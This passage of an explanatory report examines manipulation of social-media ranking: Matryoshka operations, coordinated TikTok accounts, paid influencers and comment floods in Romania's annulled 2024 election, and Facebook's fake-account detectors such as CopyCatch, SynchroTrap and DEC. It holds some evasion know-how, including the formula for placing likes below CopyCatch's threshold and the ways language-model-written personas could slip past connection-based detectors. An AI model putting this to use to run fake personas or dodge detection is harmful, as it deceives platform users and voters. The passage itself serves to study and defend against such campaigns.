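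Operators may have little reason to earn real views if their clients pay by volume. Nimmo notes that former employees of the Internet Research Agency described an obsession with numbers, including daily posts and comments, likes, and retweets. Meta reports that influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and contractors. A contractor who must show a client large numbers can buy 100,000 views more easily than earn them, which would explain Matryoshka's sudden jumps. This evidence is indirect, and Matryoshka's operators may also measure success by how many newsrooms they distract.

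Both explanations can be true, because a good defence may lead operators to do poor work. If a platform removes most accounts within days, an operator has little reason to spend months on a convincing persona and may prefer low-effort spam. Some operators have responded by becoming more careful. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* finds that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X increasingly behave like people, although the company has a commercial interest in the subject. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) describes how a campaign that researchers link to Matryoshka gained real followers by taking over hundreds of genuine accounts, many of them belonging to journalists, academics and filmmakers.

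Platforms hold most of the data needed to tell whether their defences or the operator's own failings limited an operation's reach. They would need to publish when each removed post went up and came down, how many real people saw it, and whether the ranking had demoted it. Researchers could then compare its views per hour with those of ordinary posts on the same subject from accounts of similar age and size. If the operator's posts did about as well as the ordinary ones until the platform stepped in, the defences limited their reach, whereas if they did much worse without being demoted, the operator was responsible.

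X could make one such comparison with records it should already have. It removed 20% of Matryoshka posts in the first quarter of 2025 and 73% in the second. If removals kept the audience small, the number of real people who saw an average post should have fallen sharply between those quarters. If hardly anyone saw the posts in the first quarter either, when most stayed up, removal can't be the main explanation. ISD had also attributed most of the engagement to bots in earlier investigations, so the second result seems more likely, unless X was quietly demoting the posts it left online.

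## The Romanian presidential election of 2024

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few Romanians had heard of that autumn, won the first round of the country's presidential election. Twelve days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Romanian officials blamed a covert campaign that exploited TikTok's recommender. Evidence published since confirms parts of their account and contradicts others, and nobody has measured how much the campaign changed what people saw or how they voted.

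### From obscurity to annulment

The main source on the method is VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Polls gave Georgescu less than 1% four weeks before the vote and 10.6% on 20 and 21 November. He received almost 23%, or more than two million votes. He had declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which has nearly nine million users in a country of 19 million people.

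*Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Georgescu's TikTok following grew by 2,541% in November, although he uploaded 29% fewer videos than in October. But November includes the week after his victory, when many people wanted to know who he was. Romanians made nearly two million Google searches for his name on election night alone. VIGINUM's figures stop at election day and show a smaller increase, with his followers and views tripling between 10 and 24 November.

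On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis published declassified documents from the intelligence services. The domestic service, SRI, described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had promoted Georgescu. The documents also alleged secret payments and 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, probably with a foreign government's support. DFRLab notes that the agencies gave no concrete evidence for the cyberattack claim or for an alleged advertising campaign costing €1 million.

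The court annulled the election on 6 December, citing irregularities that had distorted the vote and a lack of transparency about campaign funding. The judges could rule on both grounds without estimating how many votes TikTok had changed.

Romania reran the election in May 2025. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and he faced a criminal investigation, according to DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025). George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR, took his place as the main far-right candidate and lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, who won almost 54% of the vote.

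### How the campaign could have affected TikTok's ranking

VIGINUM describes three groups that worked for Georgescu on TikTok: a network of coordinated accounts, volunteers who took instructions on other apps, and paid influencers.

According to SRI, the coordinated accounts did very little until 11 November and then became active all at once. Almost 800 of them had existed since 2016. Each connected from its own internet address, so TikTok could not link them by address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* reports that the bots used identical hashtags and strings of emoji, and TikTok told the authorities that people ran some of the other accounts.

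The volunteers gathered on the messaging app Telegram. DFRLab archived their central channel, which opened in June 2024 and had almost 8,000 subscribers at its peak. The channel distributed more than 1,800 photos and videos for supporters to personalise and post, and directed people to a separate group for each of Romania's 41 counties. One message suggested two posts a day, which would take half an hour.

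The influencers received money for videos that urged people to vote and described an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name, as if viewers had recognised him from the description. More than a hundred influencers took part, and together they had over eight million followers. Romania's interior ministry reported that the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

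The table shows where each method would affect the kind of recommender described at the start. TikTok has not published its code, so the middle column is an inference.

| Method | Step it would affect | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of campaign videos | Gathering candidates, because filters for duplicates would miss the copies | DFRLab archived the instructions and the videos |
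| Fake likes and shares | Predicting engagement, especially for new videos | DFRLab saw regular bursts of activity but could not identify the accounts |
| Repeated comments under other people's videos | Search suggestions, and possibly the system's idea of which topics belong together | TikTok removed a large network that posted comments |
| Paid influencers | Gathering candidates for followers, then wider distribution through real engagement | Several influencers confirmed that they were paid |

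Commenting is the least obvious of these methods, because a comment counts as engagement with the video it appears under. A thousand comments praising Georgescu under a rival's video might cause TikTok to show that video to more people. Some of them would read the comments, but Georgescu would gain much more if the comments also changed what TikTok suggested next. DFRLab found his name as a suggested search on the account of Elena Lasconi, who had qualified for the run-off against him. Anyone who tapped that suggestion showed genuine interest in Georgescu, and TikTok could then recommend his videos without further help from fake accounts.

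VIGINUM makes a stronger claim, that mass comments led the recommender to put his videos directly into people's feeds. It relies on an analysis by an NGO, the Center for AI & Digital Humanism. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for search suggestions is better.

The Romanian news outlet Recorder published a test of the search route in December 2024. An entrepreneur invented a politician and used a few thousand fake accounts to give a video about him a million views in an hour, along with likes and comments. TikTok then suggested the invented politician in its search bar and, according to VIGINUM, recommended the video to real users. The test shows that TikTok was still open to this kind of attack shortly after the annulment, but neither DFRLab nor VIGINUM says how many real people saw the video.

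Critics say that TikTok failed to recognise Georgescu's account as political, so his videos escaped restrictions that applied to other candidates. TikTok called this claim "categorically false" and said in a series of election updates (TikTok, 2024) that it had classified every presidential candidate's account as political. On 20 November, Romania's electoral bureau reported campaign videos that lacked a legally required identification code. TikTok said it had blocked them in Romania, but SRI maintained that people there could still watch them.

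### Who paid

The influencers found the work through FameUp, a Romanian website that connects advertisers with influencers. FameUp named two clients, Progresia and Fundament, but VIGINUM found no trace of either online. The interior ministry reported a rate of about €78 for an influencer with 20,000 followers. At that rate, an audience of eight million followers would have cost about €31,000.

In December 2024, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had traced some of the money behind the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a governing party with its own presidential candidate. VIGINUM's report, published in February 2025, doesn't mention this. Georgescu's supporters may have hijacked a campaign that a rival had paid for, or somebody may have redesigned it to help him. Either way, the videos are weak evidence that one foreign sponsor planned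 the whole operation.

In the month before the vote, Bogdan Peschir, a Romanian citizen, sent at least $381,000 to influencers who openly supported Georgescu. He used TikTok's gift system, which lets viewers give money to live broadcasters. VIGINUM considers that the gifts could amount to campaign funding, which would break both TikTok's rules and Romanian law. Peschir replied that he enjoys tipping influencers with money he earned himself and happens to like Georgescu, according to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site. ChainCatcher also reports that he has not been charged, while VSquare, a network of investigative journalists in central Europe, reports that Georgescu's main supporter has been formally accused of buying votes. Both reports could be accurate if they describe different stages of the investigation.

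The gifts themselves would not necessarily have affected the ranking. They rewarded people for making content that real followers then watched.

### The 25,000 accounts and the 27,217

TikTok's disclosures grew over six weeks. Days after the first round, it removed a network of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu and another of 12 promoting a different candidate. An executive told the European Parliament that these networks were "very, very small", according to The European Conservative's *TikTok Says It Blocked Three “Very Small” Campaigns Targeting Romanian Elections*. On 17 December, TikTok announced that it had found another network of 4,453 accounts, run from Turkey. On 7 January 2025, it attributed 22,764 more accounts to that network, for a total of 27,217.

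| | Network described by SRI | Small network removed by TikTok | Large network removed by TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | about 25,000 | 78 | 27,217 |
| Followers | not stated | 1,781 | about 70,800 |
| Promoted | Georgescu | Georgescu | mainly AUR, and Georgescu to a lesser extent |
| Run from | unknown | Romania | Turkey, at least in part |
| Client | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The two large networks are similar in size and may overlap, but their descriptions don't match. The network TikTok described mostly supported the party of Simion, who was running against Georgescu in November. TikTok concluded that an engagement vendor had run it for a client, but did not know who or where the client was. No published list of accounts would allow anyone to compare the two networks.

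VIGINUM and many of the articles that repeat the figure of 25,000 took it from SRI's documents, so they do not independently confirm it. The large network TikTok reported is better established, since the company can see its own records and had little to gain by revealing an operation it had missed.

The accounts in that network averaged fewer than three followers and posted comments rather than videos. Their follower count is a poor measure of their reach, because viewers of other people's videos can see their comments. TikTok did not say how many comments they posted or how many people read them. At the price NATO's researchers paid for TikTok accounts in 2025, 27,217 accounts would have cost about €2,000, not including the comments.

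TikTok eventually removed the network, but too late to protect the first round. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry service that tracks disinformation, reports that the removals began in December.

TikTok was more successful at blocking fake likes than fake followers. From September to 6 December, it blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania before they registered and deleted more than 7 million others afterwards. About 13% of the fake likes it knew of therefore counted for some time, compared with about 29% of the known fake followers. These totals cover every kind of account in Romania, so they do not show how much of the fake engagement went to Georgescu.

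### The evidence on Russian direction

The declassified documents suggested that a foreign state was involved, and officials pointed to Russia. Part of their case was that the campaign looked like operations the Kremlin had run in Ukraine and Moldova, as the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* explains. This resemblance is weak evidence of who ordered the campaign, since anyone can copy a method.

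SRI had reported that a South African firm, FA Agency, offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. *Le Monde* found that the firm was a front for the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos. In its own technical work, VIGINUM then connected both to a Ukrainian advertising agency through shared web hosting, job advertisements and an office address in Kyiv. The agency's head has publicly supported Ukraine against Russia's invasion. These links don't show any Russian money, but they don't rule it out either, because a marketing firm might take a job without knowing who the final client is.

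VIGINUM concluded that the campaign's sponsor remained unknown. One press article, *France's cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania's vote*, says the report uncovered a large Russian operation, which VIGINUM did not claim. DFRLab had found no ties between the campaign and Russian-affiliated groups, and VSquare wrote that nobody had yet been able to prove Russian influence.

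In September 2025, Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, and the prosecutor general blamed Russia for a hybrid campaign against the election. The charge concerns events after the vote, so a conviction would not by itself establish who organised the TikTok accounts.

### How much of the attention was real

Georgescu has denied using troll farms and credits his online popularity to volunteers. Some evidence supports him. His most popular hashtag appeared in 51,700 videos, about six and a half for each subscriber to the Telegram channel. At the suggested two posts a day, the subscribers could have made that many in less than four days. Opponents, journalists and unconnected admirers must also have made some of the videos, so the hashtag could have reached that total without bots.

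Clips of Georgescu were also drawing views on TikTok before the coordinated accounts became active. One account that posted only clips of him received nearly 2.2 million views between August and early October. DFRLab suspects that bots contributed to these views as well. If so, the manipulation started months before SRI's network became active. Otherwise, many people were already interested in him.

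DFRLab's best evidence of automation is the timing of engagement with Georgescu's own videos. Shares and saves came in steady pulses at similar intervals, and on some videos likes rose without a matching rise in views. Real audiences usually behave less regularly, but thousands of volunteers who receive the same message at the same time could also produce bursts. DFRLab also looked at only a few videos and did not compare them with other candidates' videos.

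The total view counts are hard to interpret. DFRLab added up 1.4 billion views for the campaign's twelve most popular hashtags and compared this with Romania's population of 19 million. But a video with three of the hashtags may have its views counted three times, and the total includes views from abroad and after the election. VIGINUM cites a better figure from the European Digital Media Observatory, 73.2 million views of the main hashtag in seven days. That is about eight views per Romanian TikTok user, if all the views were real and came from Romania.

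TikTok could estimate how many of those views resulted from fake signals. It would take its records for November 2024, remove the likes, follows and comments of accounts it now knows were fake, run the ranking again, and count how often Georgescu's videos still reached people's feeds. The estimate would probably be too low, because the data would still include likes from real people who would not have seen the videos without the fake signals. TikTok has not published such an estimate, and no outsider has the records needed to make one.

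The effect on votes is even harder to estimate. VIGINUM acknowledges that a candidate's overexposure online isn't enough to explain why people voted for him. The polls don't help much either. If they were accurate, Georgescu's support more than doubled in the last three or four days, which would be extraordinary for any campaign. It seems more likely that the polls missed many of his supporters, in which case his rise was less sudden than it appeared.

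The official results at least show how large an effect the manipulation would have needed to get Georgescu into the run-off. He received about 2.12 million votes, and the third-placed candidate, who narrowly missed the run-off, received about 1.77 million. If the manipulation won over people who would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for minor candidates, it would have needed to gain him about 350,000 votes, or one in six of his total. Fewer would have been enough if they came from the third-placed candidate.

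Eady and colleagues found no meaningful effect in their American survey, but that result may not carry over to Romania. Romanians were choosing among many candidates, one of them almost unknown, so just making people aware of him could have had a larger effect.

The rerun gives some support to the view that the manipulation was overstated. Simion won about 46% of the run-off vote in May 2025, when TikTok, the authorities and dozens of researchers were watching closely. Millions of Romanians were evidently willing to vote for a nationalist outsider. But some of them may have been reacting to the annulment itself, and support for Simion doesn't show that Georgescu would have become known without help.

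Sceptics also object to calling the volunteers' work manipulation. DFRLab notes that such political coordination is not inherently illegal, and every party asks its supporters to share its videos. TikTok described the activity to Romanian officials as the work of "coordinated volunteers". The volunteers' attempts to disguise copies as original posts are more troubling, because they were meant to get past TikTok's rules on repeated content. But if most of Georgescu's exposure came from such volunteers, better detection of fake accounts would have made little difference.

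The secret payments and purchased comments broke TikTok's rules whether or not they changed the result. They might justify penalties, and perhaps an annulment under Romanian law, even without proof that the recommender decided the election.

### TikTok's changes and the 2025 rerun

TikTok responded quickly when researchers reported suspicious accounts. In *Skirting the Rules*, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that monitors elections, says it reported 47 accounts on 28 November 2024, of which TikTok removed 41. Less than a week later, the researchers found 48 more, some already with thousands of followers, and TikTok removed 42 of them. This was a far better response than NATO's researchers got when they reported fake accounts, but somebody was replacing the accounts as fast as TikTok deleted them.

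Before the rerun, TikTok promised better detection and labelling of political accounts, more Romanian-language experts and 120 additional specialists for its election task force, according to Brussels Signal (2025). It had already announced the specialists in December. TikTok (2025) also added an information page about the election, a media literacy campaign and more ways for Romanian institutions to report content. These measures could help the company find rule-breaking accounts sooner, but none of them changes how the recommender or the search suggestions treat a sudden flood of comments.

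In the five weeks before the May vote, Democracy Reporting International counted 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties (*323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*). DFRLab found a network of fake and apparently hijacked accounts on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram that spread pro-Russian messages. According to Dumitrescu's *Report shows large-scale operation targeting Romanian diaspora voters on TikTok*, the security company Refute identified about 32,500 TikTok videos with slogans for Simion or Georgescu, many of them copied across dozens of accounts and aimed at Romanians abroad. Refute sells protection against disinformation, and real supporters also use slogans, so its total is probably an upper limit on how much manipulation of this kind it could find.

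These studies can't show whether TikTok's defences had improved since November. The researchers looked for different things in each round and had no measure of how many real people saw the suspicious posts. Simion's defeat doesn't settle the question either, because an attack can change a ranking without getting anyone elected.

### The European Commission's case

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including those to elections. The Commission is examining whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit TikTok's recommender, how TikTok handled political advertising and paid political content, and whether it considered Romania's language and local conditions. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide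 annual turnover.

The case was still open in October 2026, when a Commission spokesperson told Romanian journalists that investigators were analysing the Romanian documents and requesting information from TikTok. The investigation now also covers every later European election, Gândul reports. Digi24's *România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* cites unnamed sources who expect it to finish at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Romanian members of the European Parliament had complained about the delay in January. One of them, Dan Barna, called for rapid response mechanisms instead of findings after the event, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

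The Commission can demand TikTok's internal records, so it is better placed than outside researchers to find out how much fake signals contributed to Georgescu's exposure. But the law doesn't require it to find this out. It could fine TikTok for assessing the risk badly without estimating how many people saw a video because of a fake account.

On 6 November 2026, in a preliminary finding on a subject other than the election, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to stop its For You feed from drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok can still contest the finding.

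## How platforms detect manipulation and retrain

TikTok has described its defences only in outline. Facebook's engineers explained theirs in much more detail in papers published between 2011 and 2021, some of them written with university researchers. The papers leave out the exact thresholds, which attackers could use, and most of the results are Facebook's own measurements.

### Layers of defence

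A fake account has to get past several defences before its likes can affect a ranking. The first is a check at registration, such as a request for a phone number or a puzzle that is hard for software to solve. Attackers can get around these checks. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe a malicious program called Koobface that forwarded Facebook's puzzles to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the machine would shut down unless they answered. Many people complied, so Koobface solved about as many puzzles as humans do.

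Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Entity Classification* that simple rules and ordinary machine learning find the vast majority of abusive accounts. According to their slides, Facebook took down 1.3 billion such accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration.

A classifier can learn from the behavior of accounts that survive this stage. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook system that judges a new account by its first few friend requests, because people respond differently to fakes and to real users. Given one fake account and one real one, it rated the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time. *TIES* (2020) describes another Facebook system, which uses the sequence of an account's interactions.

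Group detectors look for accounts that act together, even if each one seems ordinary by itself. A platform can also reduce the weight of signals it distrusts before ranking. Human investigators review difficult cases and appeals, and the platform uses their decisions to train its classifiers.

### Hiding the response

Stein and colleagues advise platforms to hide their response from the attacker. If Facebook suspects an account of phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords), it hides the account's messages from the intended victims but still shows them to the account's owner.

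A platform can leave a fake like visible but ignore it in the ranking. If the platform deletes the like instead, the vendor who sold it learns which accounts the platform has caught, and can compare them with the accounts it hasn't caught to work out why. When the like stays visible, the vendor can only watch whether posts reach more people, and reach varies for many other reasons.

Suppose a creator's posts get 1,000 views on average, with a standard deviation of 400, and fake likes would add 100 views if they worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect with an ordinary statistical test, the vendor selling the likes would need about 250 posts with fake likes and 250 without. Even then, it wouldn't know which of its accounts the platform distrusted.

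The disadvantage is that people still see the fake likes and may add real ones, as the experiment with false votes showed. Customers also see the likes they paid for, so they may keep buying.

### How CopyCatch finds a group

Facebook Pages are public profiles for organisations and businesses. In 2013, a person who liked a Page could receive its posts in their feed, and their friends might see the like. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) describe a system that searched for groups of accounts that liked the same Pages at about the same times. The researchers expected attackers to reuse the ones they had because Facebook's other defences made it hard to control many accounts.

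CopyCatch flags a group of at least n accounts that have liked the same m Pages, if the group's likes for each Page all fall within a set period. For example, if n and m were both 3 and the period were two hours, it would flag three accounts that liked the same three Pages, as long as all three liked each Page within the same two hours.

| Account | Bakery | Phone shop | Casino |
|---|---|---|---|
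| A | Mon 09:10 | Tue 14:05 | Fri 20:30 |
| B | Mon 09:40 | Tue 14:20 | Fri 21:10 |
| C | Mon 10:15 | Tue 15:00 | Fri 20:50 |
| D | Mon 09:30 | Thu 08:00 | no like |
| E | Sun 18:00 | Tue 14:30 | Fri 12:00 |

The search works as follows:

1. CopyCatch picks a like at random, such as D's like of the bakery.
2. It finds the accounts that liked the bakery at about that time, which are A, B, C and D.
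3. It looks for other Pages that these accounts liked close together, and finds the phone shop and the casino.
4. It keeps the accounts that match on enough Pages and adjusts the time period for each Page. D drops out.
5. It repeats the last two steps, usually for a fixed number of rounds, and flags A, B and C.

Each Page has its own time period, so waiting three days before liking the casino does not help the group avoid detection. The real system also tolerates some missing matches, so an account can't escape by skipping one Page. It runs many searches at once, each starting from a different random like. In Facebook's tests, the data included up to 10.4 billion likes.

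In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and found that the likes in all of them were obtained by deceit. With a sample this small, the error rate could still be as high as about 13%. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, which make real people's browsers like Pages without their knowledge, and the other four came from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery.

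Deleting all of these accounts would have punished many of the victims. Facebook instead removed some of the likes they had given in the past month, lowered the Pages' like counts accordingly, and stopped the accounts from liking Pages for another month.

The number of accounts that CopyCatch caught fell over about three months. Beutel and colleagues interpret this as a decrease in attacks, but the number would also have fallen if attackers had learned to evade CopyCatch's rule.

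### What an undetected attacker can still do

Beutel and colleagues give an example in which the rule flags 20 accounts that like the same five Pages within one week. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers who each want likes for a Page. All 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages. After that, only 19 can like each further Page in the same week, because a twentieth would trigger the rule.

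With N accounts and M Pages, a vendor who fills each order as far as possible can immediately place

(m − 1) × N + (n − 1) × M − (n − 1) × (m − 1)

likes without triggering the rule. In the example, this is 5,824 likes instead of 100,000. Any further likes have to arrive at fewer than three a day for each Page. A platform could hardly impose such a low limit on single accounts, since many real people like several Pages a day.

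A vendor can somewhat exceed this cap by planning which Pages each account likes. Under a stricter rule that flags any two accounts that share two Pages, the formula allows five likes for a vendor with three accounts and three Pages. But the vendor can place six if each account likes a different pair of Pages, because no two accounts then share more than one. Mathematicians have looked for a general answer for the largest possible number since 1951 and still haven't found one. The best upper bound that Beutel and colleagues could cite was useless at realistic sizes, because it exceeded the number of likes the vendor could place with no rule at all.

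The calculation also assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that breaks the rule. In one test run with artificial attacks, it caught nearly all the attackers in large groups but had trouble with groups barely big enough to break the rule.

Recent prices suggest that vendors get far more use out of each account than four likes. In NATO's 2025 experiment, a fake action cost about a quarter of a cent on average, and a Facebook account cost 8.6 cents. A vendor who paid that much for an account would have to use it about 34 times to recover the cost. This is a rough estimate, because vendors probably pay less for accounts and many of those actions would not be Page likes.

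### SybilRank and SynchroTrap

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services*, looked at friendships instead of likes. Their system, SybilRank, works much like TrustRank, but starts with known real users and spreads trust through friendships rather than links. It stops after a limited number of steps and ranks accounts by how much trust they receive relative to their number of friends. Moderators then inspect the lowest-ranked accounts.

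On the Spanish network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank rated most suspicious deserved suspension. When moderators followed up users' complaints instead, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Complaints alone are evidently a poor guide, which helps explain why platforms hesitate to act on a single one.

SybilRank relies on fake accounts having few friends who are real users. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and then gives their friendships less weight. At Tuenti, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are fake) was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been 10% or less on some of the accounts compared, far below its 90% figure.

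SynchroTrap extended CopyCatch's approach to other actions, including ones that an account can repeat, such as uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, count two actions as a match if they involve the same target or internet address and occur close together, for example within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is then

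matched actions ÷ all distinct actions by either account

SynchroTrap links similar accounts into groups and flags the large groups. If two accounts each upload ten photos from the same address and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. Over a longer period, it caught about 274,000 accounts a week. Specialists checked a random sample of the detections and judged more than 99% correct. In one campaign, 450 accounts advertised diet pills by uploading photos from a few IP addresses.

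The developers attribute such patterns to economics. Vendors have a limited supply of computers and addresses, and customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. A vendor can spread the work out to avoid detection, but then needs more equipment or has to deliver late.

### Deep Entity Classification

An attacker can control how many friend requests an account sends, but has much less control over how many its friends send. Xu and colleagues' Deep Entity Classification (DEC) uses more than 20,000 measurements of an account's surroundings, such as the average age of its friends' accounts and the behaviour of other accounts registered from the same IP address. It also uses data on friends of friends.

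DEC deliberately leaves out measurements of the account itself. An experimental spam detector had learned to rely on whether an account posted links. It flagged almost every account that did, and spammers could have evaded detection by putting the web address inside a picture.

Training such a system requires many examples, but human specialists are slow and expensive. They had labelled only 240,000 accounts for the training data, so Xu and colleagues split the training into two stages:

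1. A neural network learns from more than 30 million accounts that user reports, simple rules or known attacks had marked as abusive, and from 260 million apparently harmless ones. When specialists checked samples of these cheap labels, 90% to 95% were correct. The network learns to condense the 20,000 measurements into 32 numbers.
2. A second model learns from the 240,000 human labels which combinations of those 32 numbers indicate abuse.

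Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that had already passed earlier checks. At a precision of 95%, it found half of the abusive accounts, while a version without the second stage found 22%. A model that used only an account's own behaviour never reached that precision. In a separate sample that included accounts other systems had caught, DEC found 98% of the abusive ones. The share of abusive accounts a detector finds can therefore depend heavily on whether the test includes the easy cases.

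During a month in which Facebook used DEC, an average of 3.8% of its accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the share would have been 5.2% without DEC, which means DEC reduced it by 27%. DEC therefore missed almost three-quarters of the abusive accounts that the other defences had let through. On a network with two billion accounts, 3.8% would be 76 million.

Xu and colleagues found no sign that attackers had adapted to DEC during that month. They say attackers used to adapt to new detectors within hours, but Facebook had received no reports of this since DEC's launch. This is plausible, because earning the right connections is probably harder than rewording a message, but a month of data isn't enough to establish it. Specialists labelled 20,000 random accounts a day, which gives the published three-day averages a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points. If DEC had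 started to catch a tenth fewer accounts, the share of abusive accounts would have risen by about 0.14 points, which is within that margin. The count also leaves out any fake account that fooled the specialists.

DEC used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power. Removing the abusive accounts saved even more, so Facebook's total use fell.

### Attack, detection, defence and mutation

Stein and colleagues divide the contest between Facebook and its attackers into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely.

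| Phase | What happens | What Facebook tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack spreads before Facebook notices it | Shorten the phase with user reports and searches for unusual patterns |
| Detection | Facebook knows about the attack and prepares a response | Shorten the phase by adding rules and models without restarting its systems |
| Defence | The response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed | Lengthen the phase by hiding the response |
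| Mutation | The attacker looks for a way around the response | Lengthen the phase by using signals that are expensive to change |

One group of phishers first used predictable subject lines, which Facebook learned to filter. The phishers then added punctuation and images to disguise the text. Facebook responded by using spam reports and internet addresses, which forced the phishers to send messages through networks of hijacked computers.

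The attacker's profit depends on how long these phases last. Suppose an attack earns $50 an hour until Facebook stops it, and a new version costs $300 to develop. The attacker makes $100 per cycle if Facebook takes eight hours to stop each version, but loses $50 if it takes five.

Speed can therefore be worth some loss of accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today on an attack that affects 1,000 users than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. If the rates apply to those users, acting today produces 20 false positives instead of 1,000.

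The cycle also makes new defences hard to test. If Facebook tries a detector on a small share of accounts, attackers lose little and have no reason to change. They adapt only after the full launch, so the detector performs worse than it did in the trial. To check some detectors' accuracy, Facebook leaves a random sample of flagged accounts alone until they misbehave, which exposes other users to more abuse.

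### Learning from real and imaginary attackers

Adversarial training also repeats a cycle of attack and response, but the trainer controls both sides. Trainers find the disturbance that most harms the current model, and they can train on it immediately because they already know the right answer.

Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that detectors trained on known attacks can't find those the operator missed while labelling. Suppose a network contains 900 careless fake accounts and 100 careful ones, and the platform retrains its detector on the fakes it catches. If it catches 810 careless accounts and 5 careful ones, careful accounts make up less than 1% of the new training examples but more than half of the fakes still active. Retraining then mainly improves its detection of careless accounts.

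Xu and colleagues considered updating DEC continuously as new data came in, but saw little benefit because human labels take so long to collect. Meanwhile, the attacker chooses the next example and can change the kind of attack. The adversarial training formula covers only small disturbances, which don't include a vendor switching from fake accounts to browser extensions.

One advantage of training on real attacks is that someone found them worth paying for. The simulated attacks used in adversarial training may consist entirely of changes that no vendor could make or would want.

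A platform can reduce the bias in its examples by having specialists label random accounts, as Facebook does. It can also test its defences by buying fake engagement, as the NATO researchers did. The purchases would give it correctly labelled examples from current vendors on the day of delivery, including accounts that its detectors had missed.

### Personas written by AI

Facebook published these results before ChatGPT existed. Language models can now give every fake account its own style and interests, which removes many of the clues that exposed earlier campaigns, such as the identical hashtags in Romania and the meaningless strings of dictionary words in Turkey.

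CopyCatch uses only which Pages accounts like and when, so better writing does not affect it. A vendor whose accounts write well still has to deliver likes to the same customers by the same deadlines. Better writing does not affect Elmas's burst detector either. Technical traces can also remain, such as the identical creation dates that helped Maldita.es connect TikTok accounts.

The average removal rate in the NATO experiments more than doubled in 2025, even though vendors had easy access to language models. This doesn't suggest that AI has made bulk accounts undetectable. But most of the purchased engagements were likes, views and shares, which require no writing.

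AI may do more damage to detectors that rely on connections. DEC works because fake accounts struggle to form normal connections with real people, and those that try tend to have their friend requests rejected. A persona that can hold a conversation should get fewer rejections. The newer fake accounts that Cyabra examined joined real conversations, which is consistent with this.

In laboratory tests, which provide the clearest measurements, detectors found far fewer of Nguyen and colleagues' AI-controlled accounts than accounts from earlier attacks. But those detectors were generally unreliable, and they lacked the data on logins, devices and internet addresses that a platform can see. Facebook could learn more by having specialists label another random sample of accounts and calculating DEC's detection rate separately for those that post AI-written text. The specialists would need technical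 records as well as the posts, because otherwise they would mistake the most convincing fake accounts for real people.

### Mistakes about real users

On a large platform, even very precise detectors wrongly flag many innocent users. At 99% precision, SynchroTrap's 274,000 detections a week would include about 2,700 mistakes. DEC's precision stayed at or above 97% during the month it was measured, and Facebook credits it with finding hundreds of millions of abusive accounts in more than two years. If it flagged 200 million accounts at that precision, up to six million were not abusive.

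Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Attackers often give their fake accounts a young age, so a model that used age could learn to treat being young as a sign of a fake account. Xu and colleagues removed age, gender and country from DEC for this reason. They found no significant differences between groups in their data, but warned that retraining could introduce some.

An attacker might try to get a real person flagged by sending them friend requests from fake accounts. Xu and colleagues consider this difficult, because the victim would have to accept several of the requests, and DEC ignores requests that people decline or leave unanswered.

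Some real users behave like spammers without meaning to, for example by sending friend requests to many strangers. In 2011, Facebook usually responded by explaining how to use the site differently, and Stein and colleagues report that this substantially reduced unwanted requests.

People whom DEC flags can complete a challenge or ask for a human review. But if a platform ignores someone's likes without telling them, they don't know there is anything to appeal.

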